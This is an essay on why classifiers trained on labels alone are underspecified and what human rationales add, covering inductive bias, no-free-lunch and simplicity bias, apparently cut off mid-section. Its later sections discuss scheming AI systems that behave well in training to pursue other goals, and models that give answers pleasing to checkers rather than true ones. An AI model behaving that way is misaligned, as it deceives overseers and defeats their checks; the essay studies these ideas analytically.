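# Why training a neural classifier on labels alone leaves its function open, and what human reasons add

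## What does it mean to train a classifier on labels alone?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as phishing and safe emails, or photographs with and without a cow. The correct category for an input is its label. Most classifiers come from supervised learning, in which people collect example inputs, label each one, and run an algorithm that adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. Label-only training uses only these inputs and labels. If a person marked an email as phishing because a stranger was asking for a password, the training data would include the email and the label "phishing", but not the person's reason.

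Many different rules can match the same labels, including some that no person would endorse. One proposed remedy is to collect people's reasons for the labels as well. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had annotators highlight the evidence for each label, mainly so that a classifier could learn from fewer examples. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) makes the stronger claim that without reasons to guide them, models have "too much freedom in choosing their decision functions". This claim is also relevant to language models, because developers train them on examples of good answers in much the same way.

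### What the training adjusts

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, defines the training set as a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ), each an input with its label. The learning algorithm takes this list and returns a function h that gives a label for every possible input, including those not on the list. The training error is the share of the m examples that h labels incorrectly.

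The algorithm picks h from a hypothesis class, the set of all functions that a given model could compute. Ajeya Cotra, in her *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, describes the class as a template with blanks. In the template y = ax + b, each choice of the numbers a and b yields a different straight line, and the class is the set of all such lines. A neural network is a larger template whose blanks are adjustable numbers called weights. It multiplies the input numbers by weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this through several layers. Each setting of the weights gives one function, and large networks have billions of weights.

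To choose a setting, the algorithm needs a score. The training loss is a number that falls as the model's answers get closer to the labels. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/m) × [log p(y₁|x₁) + … + log p(yₘ|xₘ)]

Here p(yᵢ|xᵢ) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label of example i. An example adds almost nothing to the loss when this probability is near 1 and a great deal when it is near 0. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, computes how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

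Fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations fits the same formula, with the text so far as the input and the next piece of text in the demonstration as the label. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) treats image classifiers, language models and networks that imitate human drivers within one framework, consisting of a hypothesis class, a loss, and a distribution that describes how likely different inputs are.

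### Six emails and 1,024 functions

An email filter might receive four yes/no features of each message: whether it asks for a password (P), whether the sender is unknown (U), whether it contains a link (L) and whether it was sent at night (N). In the examples below, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The first six emails are the training set, and the seventh is new.

| P | U | L | N | Label | "P and U" | "Sent at night" |
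|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | phishing | phishing | phishing |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | phishing | phishing | phishing |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | safe | safe | safe |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | safe | safe | safe |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (none) | phishing | safe |

Four yes/no features allow 2⁴ = 16 different emails. A classifier gives each email one of two labels, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible classifiers. A function is consistent if it gives the right label on every training example, whatever it does elsewhere. The six labels fix six of the 16 answers and leave ten open, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions are consistent. Each label halves the number of candidates. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) expresses the same limit in terms of information, where a label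 with two possible values supplies one bit. Six labels therefore supply six of the 16 bits needed to choose one function out of 65,536.

A person would probably give the rule "P and U", since a stranger who asks for a password is suspicious at any hour. "Sent at night" fits the six training emails equally well, but the two rules disagree on eight of the ten emails outside the training set. The harmful case is in the last row, where the night rule lets through a stranger's daytime request for a password.

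Another of the 1,024 functions labels only the two phishing emails in the training data "phishing" and everything else "safe". Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use a similar predictor to show how learning can fail. In their example, a newcomer to an island wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty. A predictor that memorises the papayas already tasted and labels all others "not tasty" has zero training error, but in their set-up it is wrong about half of all papayas.

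For any email outside the training set, 512 of the 1,024 consistent functions output "phishing" and 512 output "safe". If all of them count equally, a vote among them is tied, and the labels give no guidance about new emails.

A very small network can compute either rule with the same loss. The network adds a constant to a weighted sum of the four features, then uses the logistic function to turn the result into a probability of phishing. If the weight on N is 10, the other weights are 0 and the constant is −5, the network computes "sent at night". If the weights on P and U are 10 each, the others are 0 and the constant is −15, it computes "P and U". Both settings produce +5 on each phishing email and −5 on each safe one before the logistic function is applied. Their cross-entropy is the same on every training example, about 0.0067, and no measurement on those six emails can tell them apart.

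Underspecification means that several functions do equally well on the training data and the test. Cotra illustrates it with pictures in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). Suppose that every object called a "thneeb" in the training images has the same shape and is also red. A network may then learn to recognise redness when its programmers meant shape. Cotra points out that the network has made no logical error, since both rules fit every image, though the programmers might call the result a failure.

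A similar problem arises on a larger scale in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. Most current alignment methods shape the training data, and the paper concludes that ordinary testing alone cannot establish that a system is safe.

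### Inductive bias and distribution shift

Training still ends with one function, so something other than the labels must select among the functions that fit them. This is the learner's inductive bias. Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another "other than strict consistency with the instances", as quoted in a 1995 survey by Gordon and desJardins. The survey distinguishes representational bias, which is in the functions a model can express, from procedural bias, which is in how the algorithm searches among them. For a neural network, these correspond roughly to architecture and training procedure. The one-sum network above has a strong representational bias because no setting of its weights computes "exactly one of P and U".

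Animals have such biases too. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe experiments in which rats learned to avoid a food that made them sick but did not learn to avoid a food that came with an electric shock, even after many trials. This bias suits a world where bad food causes nausea but not shocks. B. F. Skinner's hungry pigeons had no bias to protect them from a false association. A machine fed them at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and they kept repeating whatever they happened to be doing when the food first arrived.

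A learner needs some bias, but that bias may not match human judgement. Many training procedures, for example, add a small penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In the email network, that sum (leaving out the constant) is 100 for "sent at night" and 200 for "P and U", so between these two settings the penalty favours the night rule.

How much harm the wrong choice does depends on which emails arrive later. Learning theory usually assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution that the classifier will meet in use. On that assumption labels can achieve a good deal. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that, if a finite hypothesis class H contains a perfect function, then

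m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε

examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every consistent function in the class has an error rate of at most ε. For all 65,536 email functions, an error rate of 10% and a confidence of 95%, the formula gives 141 emails, many of them repeats.

The guarantee covers only the error rate under the training distribution. Suppose that while the training data are being collected, strangers ask for passwords only at night and no other email arrives at night. Then the rule "sent at night" classifies every email from that period correctly, and a million more labels from it would not show that the rule is wrong. If the attackers later switch to office hours, a filter that uses this rule fails. A difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use is a distribution shift. A feature like N, which predicts the label in the training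 data but isn't what the label means, is a shortcut. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a cow detector trained and tested on cows in grassy fields, which may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand.

Inputs that are merely rare cause a similar problem. In another of their examples, a network learns to drive by imitating people. One version predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better than another but handles rare hazards much worse. That version can still have the lower average loss because hazards make up so little of the data.

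### What a rationale adds

A rationale is a human's reason for a label. Annotators may highlight phrases in a text, as in the work of Zaidan and colleagues, mark regions of an image, or write sentences. Hancock and colleagues prefer sentences because some reasons, such as the absence of a certain word, can't be highlighted in the input. One of their tasks was to decide whether a news sentence implies that two people are married. An annotator answered "true" for one and explained that "her husband" appeared within three words of the second person's name.

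Rationale supervision is training that scores the model on such reasons as well as on labels. Most methods add a second, auxiliary term to the loss. In the form given by *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021), it reads

joint loss = label loss + λ × rationale loss

The rationale loss compares two lists. The first shows how strongly each word affects the model's output. The second has a 1 for each word the human considers important and a 0 for the rest. The number λ sets the weight of this comparison.

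For the first phishing email, a person would mark P and U, which gives the list (1, 1, 0, 0). Let the rationale loss be the share of the network's weight that falls on unmarked features. This share is 0 for the "P and U" setting and 1 for the "sent at night" setting, so the two networks have the same label loss but different joint losses. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, apply the same idea to networks with many layers by penalising the output's sensitivity to input features that an expert has ruled out.

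### The argument in five premises

The case for adding human reasons to training runs as follows.

1. Labels constrain a classifier's outputs only on the inputs in the training set. This premise is mathematical, since the label loss has no term for any other input.
2. A neural network can represent many functions that are consistent with the labels. For large enough networks this is also mathematical, because a theorem says that they can represent virtually any function. Whether ordinary training ever arrives at the strange ones is an empirical matter.
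3. Nothing in the label loss gives the function humans intend a better score than the other consistent functions. As a statement about the loss this is mathematical, and the two settings of the email network are an instance of it. People often mean something wider, that the whole training process, inductive bias included, does not favour the intended function. The wider claim is empirical.
4. Human rationales carry the missing information. This is empirical. It depends on whether people know and can state the reasons that separate the intended function from its rivals.
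5. Training on rationales makes the classifier use them. This too is empirical. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024), which trains partly on the rationale text alone, offers it only as an expectation that the rationales will become the model's primary basis. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, call learning from rationales intuitive but say that it "has proven elusive in practice".

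The conclusion is that developers must add human reasoning to training if they want to exclude the functions no human would endorse. Human reasoning is necessary only if nothing else, such as more varied examples or a better-suited inductive bias, would exclude the same functions, which is a further empirical assumption.

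## Can a network fit any function that agrees with the labels?

The six phishing labels left 1,024 functions that fit, a small number only because four yes/no features allow 16 different emails. With n such features there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a function can give either label to each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions. Adding a fifth feature raises the number of functions from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion. In the essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers forty features, or five bytes of data. They allow about 1.1 trillion inputs and 2^(2⁴⁰) functions, a number with roughly 331 billion digits.

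Each label on a new input still halves the number of consistent functions, but a million labels would lower the exponent, 2⁴⁰, by less than one part in a million. A learner that initially treated all these functions as equally likely would have to see the label of every possible input before it could identify the right one.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with a learner that considers only simple rules, in which each feature either must have a particular value or doesn't matter. With forty features, 64 labels can be enough to single out a rule, provided that each label eliminates half of the remaining candidates. The email filter has 82 such rules, counting the rule that nothing is phishing, and five of them agree with the six labels: "N", "P and N", "U and N", "P and U", and "P, U and N". If a person labels the seventh email, a stranger's daytime request for a password, as phishing, only "P and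 U" still agrees with the labels. Among all 65,536 functions, 512 agree with the same seven labels. The restriction to simple rules excludes far more functions than the labels do, which is why Yudkowsky calls learning "nearly all inductive bias".

### No free lunch

For any unlabelled email, half of the 1,024 consistent functions output "phishing" and half output "safe". This is because reversing a consistent function's output on that email alone gives another function that still agrees with all six labels. The 1,024 functions therefore form 512 pairs, and the two functions in each pair differ only on that email.

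Suppose that any of the 1,024 functions could be the true rule. A filter that uses "P and U" gets all ten unlabelled emails right under one of them, all ten wrong under another, and exactly five right under 252. The same counts hold for the night rule and for the function that memorises the two phishing emails. Averaged over all 1,024 functions, each filter gets five of the ten emails right.

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proved a general version of this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. For any two learning algorithms, there are "as many" target functions for which the first does better on inputs outside the training set as there are for which the second does. This holds even when one algorithm is cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on data held back from training, and the other picks the method that does worst.

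The conclusion depends on the average giving every function equal weight. If all functions are equally likely, the label of each new email is a coin toss, independent of every label so far. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years but, under this assumption, is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that weighting all functions equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert never justified it. They also quote his caveat that he did not claim all algorithms were equivalent in practice.

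Real labels don't look random. A list of random labels almost never has a description much shorter than the list itself. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and of a similar collection with 100 classes. Even with the network included, the compressed file was much shorter than the plain list, and they rejected the hypothesis of uniformly random labels with extremely high confidence.

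A weaker theorem holds without the uniform assumption. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it, any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. An algorithm's success therefore depends on how well its inductive bias suits the problems it is applied to. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this fit as an inner product of two vectors, one for the algorithm and one for the real distribution of target functions.

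The theorem therefore only partly supports the case for human reasons. It shows that labels need a supplement, but that supplement could be a well-chosen architecture instead of a rationale.

### What a network can represent

A neural network can compute any of the 65,536 functions. The count alone doesn't prove this, but for yes/no features we can construct the network directly. Each hidden unit, which sits between the network's input and output, takes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function to it. To detect an email with P, U and N but no link, a unit can have weights of +1 on P, U and N and −1 on L, and switch on when the sum exceeds 2.5. Only that email reaches 3. Sixteen such units, one for each possible email, are enough to compute any of the functions, because the output layer only has to add up the units for the emails it should call phishing. With forty features, the same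 construction could take about a trillion units.

For inputs that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a pixel, the corresponding result is the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one hidden layer, which compute

G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N)

Here σ is a function that goes from 0 to 1, such as the logistic function. Hidden unit j has weights yⱼ, constant θⱼ and output weight αⱼ. Cybenko proved that for any continuous function f of inputs between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε > 0, some network of this form differs from f by less than ε at every point.

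The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explain the idea with pictures. As a unit's input weight grows, its output approaches a sudden step. The difference between two steps is a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve.

A classifier's output jumps from one label to another at a boundary, so a continuous network has to get some points near it wrong. Cybenko showed that the total volume of misclassified points can be made as small as we like, but his theorem doesn't guarantee where they lie. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) covered a much wider class of functions, including discontinuous ones. Hornik (1991) extended the result for continuous functions to any σ that is continuous, bounded and not constant.

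These theorems do not limit the size of the network, and Cybenko's does not limit the weights either. Chong (2020) proved in *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* that on the order of ε^(−n) hidden units suffice to approximate a continuous function of n inputs to within ε. At a tolerance of 0.1 and ignoring constant factors, that means 10 billion units for ten inputs, and ten times as many for each additional input. Smoother functions allow smaller networks. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a size of order ε^(−n/k) for functions of n inputs with k derivatives.

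The theorems also don't cover training. The *Pre-Strings Lectures* stress that good weights may exist without gradient descent ever reaching them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about AI, adds that the theorem presupposes a stable target function. Phishing may not have one, since attackers change their methods.

### Fitting random labels

Reproducing the labels of a finite training set takes a much smaller network than approximating a function everywhere. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labels on n distinct examples of d numbers each.

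Their proof first projects the examples onto a line so that each lands at a different point. They then place one unit's threshold just before each point, and each unit outputs zero up to its threshold and rises steadily after it. Only the leftmost unit affects the leftmost example, so its weight can be chosen to give that example the right output. The next unit then corrects the next example without changing the one before, and so on. The direction of the line takes d weights, the thresholds take n, and the units' output weights take another n.

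CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 28 × 28 pixels with three colour channels. By their formula, 102,352 weights are enough to fit any labelling of these images. They trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, on the same images, and it had 1,649,402 weights.

To test whether ordinary training finds such fits, they then replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks with the same settings as before. They repeated the test on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The results below are for Inception networks without explicit regularisation (measures, such as weight penalties, that make a network less likely to fit noise).

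| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Networks trained on random labels did no better on test images than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Yet training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. The CIFAR-10 networks also fit the training data perfectly when the researchers replaced the images with random noise. On ImageNet, a network trained with a weight penalty and dropout, which switches off random units during training, still reached 91.18% training accuracy on random labels. The one exception was AlexNet, an older network, which failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels once the researchers added a weight penalty.

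These results undermined a common explanation, that classifiers work on new inputs because their hypothesis class is too limited to fit noise. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit noise. For each random assignment of the labels +1 and −1 to the training examples, one finds the function in the class that matches the labels best, and the complexity is the average quality of that match over many assignments. A low value guarantees a small gap between training and test error. If a class can fit any random labels, the value is about 1 and there is no useful guarantee. The VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class can label in every possible way, also gives no useful guarantee for such a class.

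The network's capacity is also a problem for the sample-size formula m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε. If each weight of the small Inception network takes 32 bits, the class could contain up to 2^52,780,864 functions. For an error rate of 10%, the formula then gives about 366 million images, while the training set has 50,000.

Zhang and colleagues also ruled out uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's result can change when one example changes. This measure doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same for the network with 85.75% test accuracy and the one with 9.78%. Their paper prompted a large research effort, but *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that no satisfactory explanation had emerged.

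The experiment doesn't fully support the argument about labels, because the useless functions came from useless labels. With the true labels, the same network and procedure produced a fairly good classifier. The argument still needs an example of a network that fits the true labels perfectly and does badly on new images.

### Perfect fits that generalise badly

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced such networks. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies, then used its weights as the starting point for training on the original images with their true labels. The first stage did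 not need the true labels.

The table gives their results for ResNet18, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Training on the true labels | Test accuracy from a random start | Test accuracy from the random-label start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With a weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
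| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Data augmentation here means random crops and mirror images of the training photographs. Momentum carries part of each weight change into the next step.

With plain SGD, networks from both starting points fit the training labels perfectly, but their accuracy on new images differed by almost 29 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern across four network designs and four image collections, with a drop of up to 40 points on CIFAR-100. The weights of the networks from the random-label start changed little during training. Relative to the size of the final weights, ResNet18's weights moved 0.95 from a random start but only 0.21 from the random-label start. Plain SGD changed the random-label networks only enough to fit the true labels, so they kept much of the bad function.

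This is good evidence that true labels and a perfect score alone don't exclude a bad function, even one that gradient descent can reach. It is weaker evidence about normal practice, because nobody first trains a classifier on random labels, and the same plain procedure did much better from a random start because of the inductive bias of training. The bad network still classified 56% of new images correctly, far above chance, so it was very different from a function picked arbitrarily from all those that fit the labels.

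Augmentation, a weight penalty and momentum together removed the whole deficit without any human rationales. Augmentation relies on the human judgement that a mirror image of a cat is still a cat, but that is one general assumption about images rather than a reason for each label.

Theoretical work from 2026 also separates capacity from training. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the approximation properties of shallow networks as relatively well understood, but says that many other aspects of deep learning still lack a thorough mathematical explanation. *Why machines will still not rule the world* accepts that capacity is not the bottleneck, but denies that this proves a network can learn the right function. Theory also shows that a network can learn wrong functions that fit every label and that no human would endorse, but it does not show that the network will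 learn them.

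## If so many functions fit, why do trained networks not behave arbitrarily?

Trained networks do not behave arbitrarily because training does not pick at random among the functions that fit the labels. A random pick would do no better than guessing on new inputs, and networks trained in the ordinary way do much better. They must therefore have a strong inductive bias towards a small fraction of the functions that fit. If that bias reliably favoured the functions people intend, human reasons would be unnecessary.

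### A built-in preference for simple functions

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias on a larger version of the email problem. Each input had seven yes/no features, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. Labels for 64 of the inputs still leave 2⁶⁴ functions that fit.

They first set the weights of an untrained ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The share of draws that produce a function f estimates its prior probability P(f), the chance that the network computes f before it sees any data. To measure a function's complexity K, they wrote its 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and applied a standard compression measure. The more regular the string, the lower its K.

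Random weights produced any given simple function far more often than any given complex one. The probability P(f) of a function f fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel. A function with K = 100 is about 2⁸⁰ times less likely than one with K = 20, but there are about 2⁸⁰ times as many of them. The network is therefore about as likely to start with a simple function as with a complex one, whereas a function drawn uniformly from all 2¹²⁸ possible functions is almost certain to be complex.

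To test whether this preference explains good performance, the researchers weakened it in networks whose units apply the tanh function, an S-shaped curve, by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks to fit 64 inputs perfectly and tested them on the other 64. The weakly biased network made many more errors when the true function was simple, but both did poorly when it was very complex. A learner that chose uniformly at random among the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. This agrees with Tom Mitchell's 1980 proof, cited in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), that a learner without bias can't outperform memorisation.

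Even in the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. But there were so many complex functions that the network usually computed one of them.

Mingard and colleagues also predicted roughly how complex a function gradient descent would find. They multiplied the prior by (1 − ε)ᵐ, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random training examples. The match between prediction and result suggests that much of the bias is already present in the architecture and initial weights. Tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs gave similar patterns, though those networks were too large for the full calculation. The researchers aim to explain why large networks generalise at all, and they allow that gradient descent may add other useful biases.

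In another experiment, the researchers discarded every function above a complexity limit. Raising the limit made the uniform learner steadily worse, but it barely affected the strongly biased network because that network rarely picks complex functions, even when the hypothesis class includes many of them.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a restriction that removes functions from the class. His running example fits a curve

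f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J

to data, with a penalty on each squared weight that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, many wild curves pass through every point, but the line has the lowest penalty. If the data bend, the higher powers are still available.

An old theorem explains why such a preference helps. The sample-size formula for finite classes depends on the size of the class, so it gives no useful guarantee for large networks. Wilson uses a bound that depends on the prior probability of the particular function h that training finds. For error rates and n examples, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ

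true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If a trained network h can be compressed to C bits, a suitable prior P makes ln(1/P(h)) at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a true error at most 8.4 percentage points above its training error. At 10,000 bits the gap is at most 26 points, and at the 52.8 million bits of the uncompressed Inception network the bound gives no guarantee. The bound doesn't depend on whether the same architecture could have fitted random labels.

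These results seriously weaken any argument that a network will behave badly just because many functions fit its training labels. They leave open whether the simple function a network finds is the one people meant.

### The smiling-face classifier

Writers on AI alignment were debating this question long before those measurements. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and hard-wiring what they learned as the values of more capable machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than people and would not mistake a molecular smiley face for a real smile.

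Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) answers that reply. It applies his earlier count of possible functions to small black-and-white images. Suppose the training set contains photographs of smiles, labelled positive, and of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. One function that fits these labels also counts molecular smiley faces as smiles, and another does not. Yudkowsky argues that the function the machine learns depends on how it performs induction, while the correct function depends on what people want.

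He also explains why the right answer seemed obvious to Hibbard. A person who rejects the molecular face draws on values and plans. These played no part in sorting the photographs, because nobody had to consider such a case, so the labels do not reflect them.

About sixteen years later, commenters on the essay reopened the argument. The essay had mocked the idea of learning chess by training a network on won and lost games, and one commenter pointed out that neural networks had since learned to play chess from such data. Another argued that the essay relied on counting possible concepts and was too pessimistic about inductive bias. That commenter had asked a language model about the molecular smiley face, and it answered as a person would. Others replied that developers train such models to produce answers that people rate highly, so a correct answer was to be expected and is little evidence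 of what a system would pursue.

The charge that Yudkowsky overlooked inductive bias is only partly fair. His essay describes supervised learning as almost entirely a matter of inductive bias and warns that the bias may not match what the user has in mind. He lacked evidence about how often it would match, and the success of neural networks since then supports his critics. However, the language model is a poor test of learning from labels alone. It was trained on a great deal of text in which people describe smiles, pictures and happiness and argue about what matters, which provides much more information than photographs labelled "smile" and "not a smile".

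### What counting can predict

An argument much like Yudkowsky's came up in an online discussion of automated ontology identification, a hypothetical method that would reliably extend a person's concept from easy cases they had labelled to hard ones. One participant suggested proving it impossible by describing two situations with the same labelled easy cases but different correct answers to some hard case. A method that receives the same information in both situations must get one of them wrong. Another participant objected that this reasoning would imply that all statistical learning is impossible. Someone who labels pictures of cats and dogs might always have had a slightly different question in mind, yet in practice classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs.

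The proposed proof rules out a guarantee that covers every conceivable situation, as the weaker no-free-lunch theorem does. It does not imply failure in the situations that actually arise, so the cat-and-dog classifier is a fair reply. The same participant added that people learn each other's concepts from very few examples, and can tell when someone has understood, without treating one another as black boxes. This supports the case for reasons, since two people who disagree about an example can ask each other why.

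Belrose and Pope (2024) made the general objection at length in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were responding to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. According to the argument, very many goals would give a system a motive to scheme, while only a few specific goals would make it do well in training without scheming, so training is more likely to produce a schemer, other things equal.

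One objection to predicting a network's behaviour by counting the functions that fit its training data is that the same reasoning implies networks should almost always fail on new data. Many more functions memorise the training data than generalise from it. For example, one network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, and of the functions that fit those 992 problems, the share that get even half of the remaining problems right is too small for ordinary software to compute. The network still generalised. Wider networks can represent more functions that generalise badly, yet they usually generalise better than narrow ones.

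Networks can still learn bad functions, as Liu and colleagues' experiment showed. Belrose and Pope cite another experiment, in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-back data. The resulting networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on a two-class test. Normally trained networks scored 98.5% on that test, even though their weights were close to those of the bad networks.

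Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probability when we know no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle.

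The email filter's chance of catching a stranger's daytime request for a password also depends on which functions we count. It is 1/2 if we count all the functions consistent with the labels and 1/5 if we count only the simple rules. We would need to know how training weights the candidate functions before applying either figure to a real network.

Several replies accepted that counting functions is a mistake but defended counting something else. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued for counting the programs or weight settings that produce a function. Simple functions then count for more, because they leave more of the program or weights free to vary. If a program has 100 bits and a rule uses 10 of them, the other 90 can take any of 2⁹⁰ values without changing the rule. Only 2⁷⁰ programs follow a rule that uses 30 bits, so a random program is about a million times more likely to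 follow the shorter rule. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, concluded that counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent when done properly, and that neither predicts that networks will fail to generalise.

This repair fits the measurements of Mingard and colleagues, but it changes the argument. Once the candidates are weighted, a large number of bad ones matters only if their total weight is also large. One commenter gave the example of a video-game agent trained to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training episodes corrected this, although astronomically many strange rules still fitted the data. Another commenter argued that, under any reasonable weighting, most of the probability still lies with generalisations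 that people don't want. The first commenter asked why, if that were true, image classifiers and language assistants work.

Belrose and Pope go further and claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards generalising as humans want, since otherwise it would have no economic value. Commercial success is good evidence about inputs like those in training, but weaker evidence about rare or changed inputs, where a useful product can still depend on the wrong feature. In the discussion below *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, the post's author takes a more moderate position, allowing that counts give some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers train a system.

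### Simple is not the same as intended

A bias towards simplicity favours the intended function only when that function is among the simplest that fit. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith assumes for the sake of argument that training selects for some kind of simplicity, and asks whether that would favour schemers instead. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. A function that memorises the training data and gives one constant answer everywhere else is also simple in a sense, yet networks rarely learn it. Anyone who claims that simplicity favours a particular function therefore needs to define simplicity and give evidence that training favours functions that are simple in that sense.

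Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that neural networks start from the wrong prior, one that doesn't capture what people believe. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions and can check only some of the answers. The model could learn to answer truthfully, or to give whatever answer would look best to the people checking. Either policy can earn full marks on the questions people can check. The second may be simpler, because it deals only with what people can verify, and a bias towards simplicity would then favour it. Christiano bases this argument on plausibility, not on an experiment. He proposes letting people's judgements, rather than the network's bias, govern how predictions extend to new cases.

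*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) provides direct evidence that a bias toward simplicity can lead a network to learn the wrong feature. Its datasets contain several features that each predict the label, and a feature counts as simpler if its decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces. The simplest feature needs one piece, with positive examples on one side and negative ones on the other. For a complex feature, the two classes alternate in five or seven bands, so the boundary needs four or six pieces.

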